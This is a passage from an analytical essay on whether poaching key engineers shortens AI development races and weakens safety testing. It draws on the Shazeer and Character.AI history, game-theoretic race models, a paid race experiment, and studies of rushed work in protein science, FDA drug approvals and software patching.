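Nolan wrote in August 2026 that a lab's pace can depend on the few people who know how to train frontier models. The high pay labs offer fits this view, which is common in the industry, but is weaker evidence for it than it looks. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing, an engineer who makes that computing 1 per cent more productive is worth $100 million a year. The lab would be right to pay that engineer a fortune even if the hire barely changed the date of its next model.

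The same sum suggests that computing power may matter more than any engineer. Character.AI, the chatbot company that Shazeer co-founded, had one of the field's best-known researchers and early success with users, but that wasn't enough. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. But its founders had left two years earlier, so the bankruptcy could also support the view that engineers matter most.

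It is also hard to tell how much Shazeer affected Google's results in his last period there, from 2024 to 2026. Google made him co-lead of its Gemini models, which matched ChatGPT's in a number of tests, according to Huxiu's commentary on his career, *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026). By the time he left in June 2026, Google was behind its main rivals again. He was there for both the rise and the decline, but so were thousands of other people and a great deal of new hardware.

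Ideas also leak between labs. Google DeepMind embargoes some sensitive papers for six months, presumably because it expects them to have lost most of their value to rivals by then. If so, an engineer who knows a lab's methods gives a competitor a head start of months at most. The ability to diagnose a failing training run should stay useful for longer, because it doesn't depend on a particular method.

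The newest objection is that AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. The Bun team used many AI agents to rewrite its own software, the kind of job that used to take a group of experienced programmers. This lowers the value of an engineer who is mainly a fast programmer, but it may raise the value of one who is good at deciding what to build or test, since that person can now direct much more work. Cheaper code also doesn't reduce the cost of the largest training runs, so Shazeer's problem of the single experiment remains.

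The first claim therefore seems likely to be true in a modest form. An experienced engineer can probably save a lab weeks, and occasionally months. The gains are probably largest at a lab that lacks the engineer's particular experience. The evidence doesn't support the idea that one hire can turn a trailing lab into a leading one.

### Habits that come with the engineer

Engineers also bring ideas about how much testing is enough, whether a known fault should delay a release, and who may overrule a tester. Researchers who study recruitment have often found that new hires tend to repeat what they did in earlier jobs. Kim interviewed one person who had worked at a start-up until a large technology firm bought it in 2014. This person said that at big companies "the priority is minimizing mistakes", while small companies "swing for the fences".

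An engineer who joins alone will probably adapt to the new firm's habits, because they have to use its testing tools, get colleagues to approve each change, and follow a release process that other people control. A whole team can arrive with its own manager, code and routines, and if the buyer leaves it alone, its members may keep approving one another's work much as before. Careful habits can carry over in the same way, and some of the people Meta gained from Scale AI had worked on evaluating models.

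Kim's later results offer indirect support. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the published version of his research, reports a smaller difference in turnover between acquired workers and regular hires when the founders stayed together and when the buyer kept the start-up separate. Kim suggests that these arrangements preserve what the team built up by working together. They might also preserve its way of releasing software, and a lab that wants to keep an acquired team may be tempted to exempt it from the lab's own checks. However, Kim measured departures and didn't study testing.

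A lab's internal records could show which of these things happens. Suppose an engineer leaves a firm that tested each update for two days and joins one that tests for ten. If the new firm's testing time later drops, there are at least four possible explanations, and each would leave different evidence in the records.

| Explanation | The newcomer's updates | Colleagues' updates | When the change begins |
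|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomer adapts | Move from two days towards ten | Stay at ten | Over the newcomer's first months |
| The newcomer's habits spread | Stay near two | Fall first among those who work with the newcomer | After the arrival |
| An acquired team keeps its ways | Stay near two across the team | Stay at ten outside the team | On the day the team arrives |
| Managers had already decided to go faster | Near two from the start | Fall everywhere, including in distant teams | Before the arrival, or at the same time in every team |

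If the newcomer adapts, the firm's average testing time might dip for a few weeks and then recover. If managers had already decided to go faster, they may have hired the engineer for a reputation for speed, and an outsider who knew only the dates would blame the engineer for the managers' decision. Testing time is also an imperfect measure, since a newcomer might bring better automated tests that find more faults in two days than the old ones did in ten. The records would therefore have to include the faults that users found after release.

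### Noam Shazeer, Google and Character.AI

None of these explanations covers a lab whose caution drives its engineers away. At Google in 2021, the engineers left after the company made a cautious decision about a release.

Shazeer and his colleague Daniel De Freitas had built a chatbot at Google, first named Meena and later LaMDA. In an internal memo, "Meena Eats the World", Shazeer predicted that such chatbots might replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. The two wanted Google to demonstrate the chatbot publicly and put the technology into Google Assistant. Executives refused because they judged that it fell short of the company's standards on "safety and fairness", according to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that the researchers quit after management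 stalled the release.

Google may also have had commercial reasons not to release the chatbot. A product that could replace search threatened the advertising that earned most of Google's money, and an embarrassing chatbot would have hurt Google more than it would have hurt an unknown start-up. Shazeer and De Freitas couldn't release their work at Google, so they left and founded Character.AI in November 2021. Its users could chat with invented characters, most of them made by other users. By March 2023 investors valued the company at $1 billion, although it had no revenue.

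In February 2024, while Shazeer and De Freitas still ran the company, a 14-year-old user in Florida, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October, alleging that his death resulted from his long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. Families in other states also sued, and one alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that murdering his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

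The claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability. The families' lawyers argued that Google was also responsible because the founders had developed the underlying technology while working there (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Shazeer and De Freitas were also defendants in Garcia's case (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

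In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. They didn't disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). So no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm, or whether more testing would have prevented it.

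Google's refusal to release the technology in 2021 didn't keep this kind of chatbot from the public. It led the engineers to move to a company where fewer people were in a position to stop them. Google's executives had objected on safety grounds, and families later sued over Character.AI, which the same engineers had built, but the lawsuits don't show that Google was right. The published accounts of Google's reasons don't mention teenagers forming attachments to a chatbot, and Character.AI was a different product from the assistant that Shazeer and De Freitas had wanted Google to release.

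Character.AI later became more careful. In October 2025 it announced it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats and introduce age checks, according to Nolan. By then its founders had been gone for more than a year, and it was facing the lawsuits and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission. The change may have come from new leadership or from legal pressure, though the timing suggests legal pressure more strongly. A year later the chief executive attributed the company's financial problems to "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). On 4 November 2026 a court approved rules for selling the company, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

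Dozens of other employees went with the founders when they returned to Google in 2024, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). This team had a good chance of keeping its habits inside a larger firm, if any team can, because its leader was now helping to run Google's most important model. Yet Huxiu contends that Shazeer's conversational products still had to pass reviews by several departments, which stretched each round of development to months. If so, Google kept its review process even after a very senior critic of it arrived. The popularity of OpenAI's ChatGPT had already led Google to change its policy and release its own chatbot in 2023, before Shazeer came back.

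A commentator at Huxiu blames those reviews, along with limits on what Shazeer could say inside the company, for his move to OpenAI in June 2026. Shazeer gave no such reason in his own announcement. He called it "a difficult decision to move on" (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). Money or the work itself could explain the move just as well. At OpenAI he leads research on the architecture of future models, which gives him less direct influence over how the company tests its current products.

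Shazeer's departure in 2021 suggests a difficulty in studying how hiring affects safety. If careful labs tend to lose their most ambitious engineers to less careful ones, the labs that hire those engineers will also be the ones that test least, and a researcher comparing labs might wrongly conclude that the hiring had weakened the testing. A better study would compare engineers whose products a lab held back with similar engineers at the same lab whose products it released, recording how many in each group left over the next two years and where they went.

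## Does a closer race mean less safety? Models and an experiment

An engineer who saves a lab a few weeks changes how close it is to its rivals. This makes releases less safe only if labs take fewer precautions when a rival is close, which is the third claim in the argument. Many experts find that claim plausible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. Competition between developers or states, which might lead them to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest severity score. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if existing practices continue.

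Unlike opinions of this kind, formal models can explain when a lab would cut its precautions and by how much, given some assumptions about what labs want. Two researchers have also had people play a race game for money.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that several later modelling papers cite. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

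*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes c as the speed at which a firm could develop the technology without precautions, given its "talent, money, and other resources". Hiring a key engineer therefore raises c.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds first, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e is "enmity", a measure of how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

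Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by some gap and chooses a safety level s. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − gap. If it goes just below, its payoff is almost s − gap, the chance that its own hurried AI works. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). So it challenges only if

s − gap > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > gap ÷ e.

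The leader can therefore choose s = gap ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1, without provoking a challenge. If it chooses a higher s, the follower overtakes it. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula for the case in which capabilities are public.

With e = 0.8 and a gap of 0.4, the leader chooses s = 0.5. The follower would get 0.1 by conceding (0.5 × 0.2) and at most 0.1 by overtaking (0.5 − 0.4), so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose s = 0.7, the follower could get 0.14 by conceding and nearly 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

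Now suppose one engineer adds 0.1 to the capability of whichever lab employs them.

| Move | Gap afterwards | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The follower hires the engineer from the leader | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| The follower hires the engineer from a university | 0.3 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| The leader hires the engineer from a university | 0.5 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
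| The leader hires the engineer from the follower | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |

In this model, a hire can make the outcome safer or more dangerous, depending on the direction of the move. Hiring an engineer from the other lab has twice the effect of hiring the same person from elsewhere, because the other lab loses what the hiring lab gains.

Labs further back affect the result only if they change the gap between the top two. If a lab in distant third place hires the engineer from the second, the leader's advantage grows to 0.5, so the leader can be more careful. Meta's recruiting in 2025 took people from several leading labs at once, so under these assumptions it could have made the leader either more or less careful. The 2026 moves from Google to OpenAI and Anthropic probably left Google further behind, but they didn't necessarily widen the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, which is the gap that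 would matter if those two were in the lead.

The size of the effect is unknown, because nobody knows how many units of c an engineer is worth. If the engineer in the example is worth 0.01 instead of 0.1, moving them from the leader to the follower lowers the leader's safety by only 0.025.

The model also assumes that only one team's AI is released, so only the winner's precautions matter. In practice the slower lab releases its product too, as Meta and OpenAI have both done with personal agents. If both teams in the example released, the follower's product would be the more dangerous. The leader limits its precautions to 0.5 because the follower is ready to release with precautions of just 0.1. Without that threat, the leader could be more careful. When the gap narrows to 0.2, the follower's precautions drop to 0.05. A hire that narrows the gap therefore makes both labs less careful.

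Enmity, e, matters as much as the gap. If e rises from 0.8 to 1 while the gap stays at 0.4, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If e instead falls to 0.4, the leader takes complete precautions. Disputes over staff might make labs more hostile, but e measures how much a lab dreads a rival's success, which isn't quite the same as resenting its methods. For a company, e probably depends more on how much money the winner would take from everyone else.

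### More labs, or more engineers

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. With a maximum of 1 and enmity of 0.8, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 38% | 75% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 80% |
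| Everyone's capability | 59% | 79% |

Risk rises with the number of teams in every row. When capabilities are public, this is because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability when five teams compete than when only two do. The average gap between them is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

Hiring can change the number of teams in the race. Jeff Dean and his colleagues may have added one when they left Google to found Discovery Loop. A licence-and-hire deal that leaves a start-up unable to compete removes a team, which would make the race safer in this model.

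Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay the same, adding firms shifts a larger share towards speed.

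Once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI can now be expected to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this is because a catastrophe would affect firms "whether they're in the market or not", so each may as well try to win.

When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on safety also depends on that critical number. With few firms, the extra resources can make AGI safer because firms use some of them for safety, but with many firms the risk goes up. Engineers are one such resource, so an influx from universities or other industries might reduce the risk in a small market and raise it in a crowded one. Poaching, by contrast, moves engineers between labs without adding to the total.

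Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of adding labs. In the model, labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe would destroy what every lab has at stake.

| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
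|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that three labs would choose to spend 50 per cent. The figures are therefore not forecasts. The differences between the cases come from the model, but they depend on those starting figures.

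Labs race in Gan's model because a faster lab is more likely to win the commercial prize and because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. If speed no longer helped a lab to win, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent. If speed still helped but each lab counted the full danger of its own research, the chance would fall to 33 per cent. Competition therefore seems to matter more than indifference to the harm to others, although the two reinforce each other.

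The racing labs in the table are identical, so these results don't show what happens when a hire moves one lab closer to another. But under Gan's setting, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5. A one-month head start, which a key hire might bring, would improve those odds by about 8 per cent. If the prize were large enough, a lab might cut some testing to get even this modest advantage.

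### What labs know about each other

An engineer who changes labs also knows how far the old lab has progressed. Armstrong and colleagues found that such information can be dangerous, and that a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Real labs know roughly what they can build, so it is more useful to compare teams that know only their own capability with teams that know everyone's.

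With two teams, enmity of 0.8 and a maximum capability of 1, sharing information about capabilities lowers the risk slightly, from 63 to 59 per cent. If the maximum is 2, capability matters more relative to skipping precautions, and sharing raises the risk from 27 to 35 per cent. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only when it is weak, and a weak team seldom wins when capability varies widely. A team that also knows its rival's capability takes risks whenever the two are close, even if both are strong.

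In these races, each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. When the leading firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

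What the firms do depends on how large that risk is. Below a lower limit, both race. Above an upper limit, a race at full speed can't last, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival didn't. The limits are

(1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α,

where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's capability lowers them. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

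Between the two limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the risk is 0.9. If the firms start level and both keep pace with safety knowledge, each earns 0.40 for every unit of its initial rate of profit. If both race, each earns about 0.345. A firm with a small lead that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, earns 0.340. Both firms would prefer a slower race, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to keep racing.

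A narrow gap has a different effect here than in the two-team race. In the cautious outcome, the leader lets the follower catch up, and then both develop no faster than safety knowledge allows. A leader with a small lead gives up less by waiting, so a hire that narrows the gap could make it easier for the labs to slow down together, provided each expects the other to do so.

Which model fits better depends on what the labs think they are racing for. Labs that expect to compete for years over successive products can respond to each other's launches, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A lab that expects the next system to settle the contest has less reason to care about later responses, so the earlier model fits it better. Personal agents look more like the first case because users can switch between them, although an agent that already has access to someone's email and accounts may be hard to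 leave.

Secrecy is more dangerous when firms can respond over time. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a case where a firm's new models stay hidden until it deploys them, so it can speed up and build a lead before its rival reacts. The longer this delay, the harder it is to sustain a slow pace. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay. Engineers who change jobs might also shorten it, though less reliably, and each lab would then know that it couldn't hide a burst of speed for long.

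Gan's model gives another reason to think leaks might help. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and racing labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Engineers who move often between labs spread findings only slowly and in part. But if their moves made a head start count for half as much, the chance of catastrophe in the model with three labs would fall from 75 to 49 per cent.

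One careful lab may not be enough to slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because shared limits reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals. He and his coauthors also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety, its competitors should slow down too. But Gan finds that this depends on the prize for winning. Rivals slow down when the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, but when it is smaller, a little restraint by one lab can make the others speed up. So a lab that loses impatient engineers because of its strict testing can't count on its rivals becoming stricter.

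### When a hire makes safety cheaper

Some key engineers build better tests or find faults faster, which reduces the time that precautions take. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider such a hire, but their two-team race can be extended to include one. Suppose a new testing engineer lets the leader gain each unit of safety by giving up 0.8 units of capability instead of 1. With a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader can raise its safety from 0.5 to about 0.67 without provoking a challenge.

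If the follower hires that engineer instead, the leader's safety falls slightly, to about 0.48. The follower can now overtake the leader while taking more precautions than before, so it is more willing to try, and the leader has to hurry to stay ahead. The engineer therefore does more for safety at the leading lab, at least when only the winner's product reaches the public.

Gan tested a similar change for all the labs at once. If safety research produced 25 per cent more knowledge and the labs kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the labs respond by raising the share of their computing power spent on capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, and the chance falls only to 66 per cent. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancels a quarter to a third of the benefit. Better testing still helps, but a lab may use part of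 the time it saves to launch sooner.

### A race game played for money

All these results depend on assumptions about how labs behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a similar situation. It builds on an earlier model from *To regulate or not* (Han and others, 2019), in which developers who ignore safety procedures move faster but bear the risk themselves.

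The researchers recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also earned more points immediately, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

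Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90 per cent, a winner who had made six unsafe moves out of nine had a 60 per cent chance of losing everything.

In the 90 per cent group, two players who always played safe could expect about 59 points each, while two who always played unsafe could expect about 7. After the first round, players in that group still chose the unsafe move about 56 per cent of the time.

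Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six coin-flip gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. The average rate of unsafe moves was 55.8 per cent in the 60 per cent group, 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent group and 64.0 per cent in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later. The higher rate in the 10 per cent group was just statistically significant when they compared the groups directly, but not in their regressions, which covered 2,888 moves by 338 participants.

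The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they didn't commit to testing in advance. The clearest pattern was imitation, with players having roughly twice the odds of choosing an unsafe move after a rival had made one. This doesn't prove that the rival's move caused the player's. The registered form of the analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gave a weaker link that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

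The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. After both players had made safe moves in a round, the one further ahead was less likely to make an unsafe move next. This effect was barely significant in the fullest regression (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out the player's first move of the game (p = 0.11). When the player had just made an unsafe move and the rival a safe one, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead more likely to make an unsafe move. The title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, therefore claims more than the data support.

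A hire that changes the gap between two labs could be enough to affect safety if labs cut testing mainly because they have fallen behind. It would matter less if they mainly copy each other's shortcuts, until one lab visibly rushed a release and the other followed.

The experiment also can't show that competition itself made people less careful, because every player had a rival. A better test would include people playing alone and give randomly chosen players a head start. To imitate poaching, the researchers could, midway through the game, take half a step from one player and give it to the other, then see whether either became less careful.

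Even in that experiment, players would differ greatly from firms. These participants earned £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5, and a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. When a personal agent fails, much of the harm falls on its users, which might make a company more willing to take risks than a player is. But a company also has lawyers, a reputation and safety staff who can object to a launch, while each player chose alone within two minutes.

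The game can show that some people will match a rival's risky behaviour even when both would earn more by being careful. That makes the third claim more plausible, but it does not estimate how much testing a lab would cut. The results may also depend on who is playing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models on the same game, and the models followed more extreme policies than people did. A chief executive who answers to investors and a board might differ from online volunteers just as much.

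## Studies of speed and quality in science, medicine and software

Frontier labs have launched too few products for anyone to test statistically whether the hurried ones turn out worse. Biologists, drug regulators and software companies have made many thousands of comparable decisions, and researchers have used their records to check whether people do worse work when they fear a rival or a deadline. The results don't measure the effect in AI, but they help explain when rushing does damage.

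### Protein structures and the race to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and they compete to publish first. A project that comes second is nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal, and its paper receives 21 per cent fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether this competition makes the science worse. A biologist with promising data can spend more months improving a structure, but each month gives a rival more time to publish first. Important proteins attract the most rivals, so Hill and Stein expected the most important structures to be the most hurried and least accurate.

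"Race to the Bottom: Competition and Quality in Science" uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, with a main sample of 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. The archive scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so the researchers didn't have to infer quality from a paper's reputation. To estimate a protein's importance, they predicted how often other scientists would cite the paper reporting its structure, using only facts known beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many earlier papers discussed it.

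They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with structures at the 10th. Teams were about 60 per cent more likely to be racing each other for the more important structures (roughly 10 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent). Teams also finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, a drop that would put an average structure in about the bottom quarter.

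Important proteins might be harder to solve, but allowing for the size of the molecule, which predicts quality well, reduced the estimate by only 10 per cent. The difference in quality also remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing important proteins can't be the whole explanation.

Their best evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, against 83 per cent for other scientists, so they have less reason to care about being first. If important proteins were only harder, quality should fall equally in both groups. The estimates, before allowing for the size of the molecule, imply these changes between a less important protein and a more important one:

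| | Other scientists | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition is the difference between the genomics groups and the other scientists. By this estimate, racing accounts for about 60 per cent of the fall in quality among the other scientists. It may account for more, because the genomics groups may also care a little about being first. The main weakness of the comparison is that the groups did not work on randomly assigned proteins. The genomics groups tended to work on smaller and less studied proteins, and they may have differed from university laboratories in other ways.

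These groups also finished their structures more than a year sooner on average, partly because they usually didn't write a paper, and the structures were at least as good. So a short project isn't necessarily a hurried one, and comparing project lengths alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about which group took more care.

A more direct test gave a weaker result. When two teams had worked on the same protein at the same time, the structure took about five months less than for uncontested proteins, but its quality was practically the same. Hill and Stein argue that actual races are a noisy measure, because scientists hurry when they fear a rival, whether or not one exists. They therefore used the fact that human proteins attract more races than those of other species, and found a clear drop in quality. But noise should have weakened the estimates for time and quality by the same proportion,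 and the quality estimate shrank far more. One possible reason is that the sample includes only the first structure released, and the team that wins a race may often be the better one.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked some to imagine a project that a rival was very unlikely to be working on too, and others to imagine one that a rival was very likely to be working on. The first group expected to finish in 17 months and the second in 11. Yet the second group's score for the checks they would do before submitting, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4 per cent lower. The difference may be small because people are reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, or because they would save time in harmless ways, such as putting other projects aside. A survey of 8,237 researchers gave similar results in most of the ten fields it covered.

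The two groups differed only in what they believed about a rival, which makes the survey relevant to hiring. When OpenAI announced it had hired Steinberger to work on personal agents, every other lab learned it had a serious rival in that market, long before he could have built anything. If product managers react as the biologists said they would, the announcement alone could have led other labs to launch earlier.

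Later teams eventually recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the best version of a protein structure took 4.1 years on average to appear. A biologist can rarely improve a poor structure without growing new crystals and repeating the experiment, which costs about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The lower end seems a safer guide, because the upper figure counts every repeated structure, including many that were no better than the first.

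### Drug reviews and their deadlines

In the United States, a drug company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. A 1992 law allowed the agency to collect fees from drug companies and set faster review targets of ten months for most drugs and six months for priority ones. Officials reviewing a drug aren't racing a competitor, so researchers can use these reviews to study time pressure separately from rivalry.

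In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that the FDA approved more drugs shortly before its deadlines and that these drugs were more likely to have safety problems later, according to a summary in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020). Three FDA researchers, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, challenged the data in the same journal that year. Carpenter and his co-authors stood by their conclusion.

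Using detailed approval records, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that decisions clustered before deadlines, and that drugs approved then had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Another team studied approvals from 2001 to 2010. Drugs that the agency approved close to the deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs, after adjustment for other characteristics, according to HealthDay's *Postmarket safety events for 32 percent of novel therapeutics*.

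The law set the time limits without regard to how dangerous each drug was, which helps to separate cause from coincidence. But the FDA can approve an easy drug early, so the drugs still waiting near the deadline probably include more of the difficult ones. This could explain why, as HealthDay reported, drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer safety events than the rest. Drugs approved just after the deadline would be a useful comparison. They should be at least as difficult as those approved just before it, so if they turned out safer, hurried reviewing would be the more likely explanation.

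*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, examined the law's overall effect and found no significant difference between drugs approved before and after 1992 in how often they received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. This doesn't rule out an effect close to the deadlines. The fees could pay for more reviewers, who may have done better work on most drugs while still rushing those near a deadline. An AI lab that shortens its testing period while doubling its testing staff might get a similar result.

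Nardinelli, one of the agency's researchers, later helped with a study that casts doubt on whether more time would have helped. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) found that most of the easily counted information available during a review didn't predict later safety problems. It concluded that reviewers might not be able to avoid these problems with the data they currently receive. If so, reviewers with more time would have approved many of the same drugs. However, a careful reviewer might notice something in a long application that the researchers couldn't count, or ask the company for another trial.

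This disagreement matters to the claim that less testing lets through harm that testing would have caught. Some failures of an AI product, like some rare side effects of a drug, may appear only after a million people have used it. Extra weeks of testing help with the failures that testers have a realistic chance of finding.

### Approvals before December and the holidays

Cohen and colleagues studied deadlines that no law imposes. Their data covered 3,312 US drug applications and 4,871 approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. Nearly 19 per cent of all approvals came in December, compared with the 8 per cent or so expected if they were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also surged at the ends of months. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries, but neither holiday had this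 effect where people don't celebrate it.

Cohen and colleagues think regulators want to finish pending work before a break. The FDA reports its output by a financial year that ends in September, so an official quota would produce a surge in September, not December. Regulators might also want to hurry approvals because the public can count approved drugs immediately, while any harm may take years to emerge.

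Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved at other times in the same year. The estimate was slightly higher for the United States than for the European Union, but the US figure was significant only at the 10 per cent level. In years when regulators had left an unusually large share of approvals until December, December drugs had even more reports each, as one would expect if hurried reviews were the cause.

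The researchers also tested two other explanations. Regulators might leave difficult drugs until the end of the year, but the December drugs were no more novel than the others in their chemistry or biological targets. Companies might time their applications to get a careless December review, but US drugs whose application dates made them due for a decision in December had no more adverse effects than the rest. The extra reports appeared only among drugs actually approved in December.

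The main problem with these reports is that a popular drug collects more of them because more people take it. Cohen and colleagues allowed for how popular and widely used each drug was, and this didn't change the result, but they describe the check only for the American data. They also estimate that hurried reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. That figure counts the extra reports of deaths as deaths that the drugs caused, and it leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, so it is best read as a rough indication that the harm could be large.

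None of this required a competitor, and an AI lab with no close rivals could also rush a launch to meet the date of its own developer conference. An outsider might then wrongly blame a race. Unlike a drug regulator, a lab earns money from the product it approves, which may increase the temptation to hurry. But a lab can change its product after launch far more easily than a company can change a drug.

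### Competition and the repair of software

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) measures quality by how long a software company takes to release a patch, which fixes a flaw in software that customers already have on their computers. It is the main evidence that competition can make products safer.

Researchers studied security flaws shared by several companies, which can happen when different products use the same code. Some flaws affected more competing products than others, so the researchers could test whether companies fixed a flaw sooner when more of their rivals had it too. The companies did, presumably because customers could compare how quickly each one responded. The researchers also found an effect when the other affected companies sold different kinds of products and weren't rivals.

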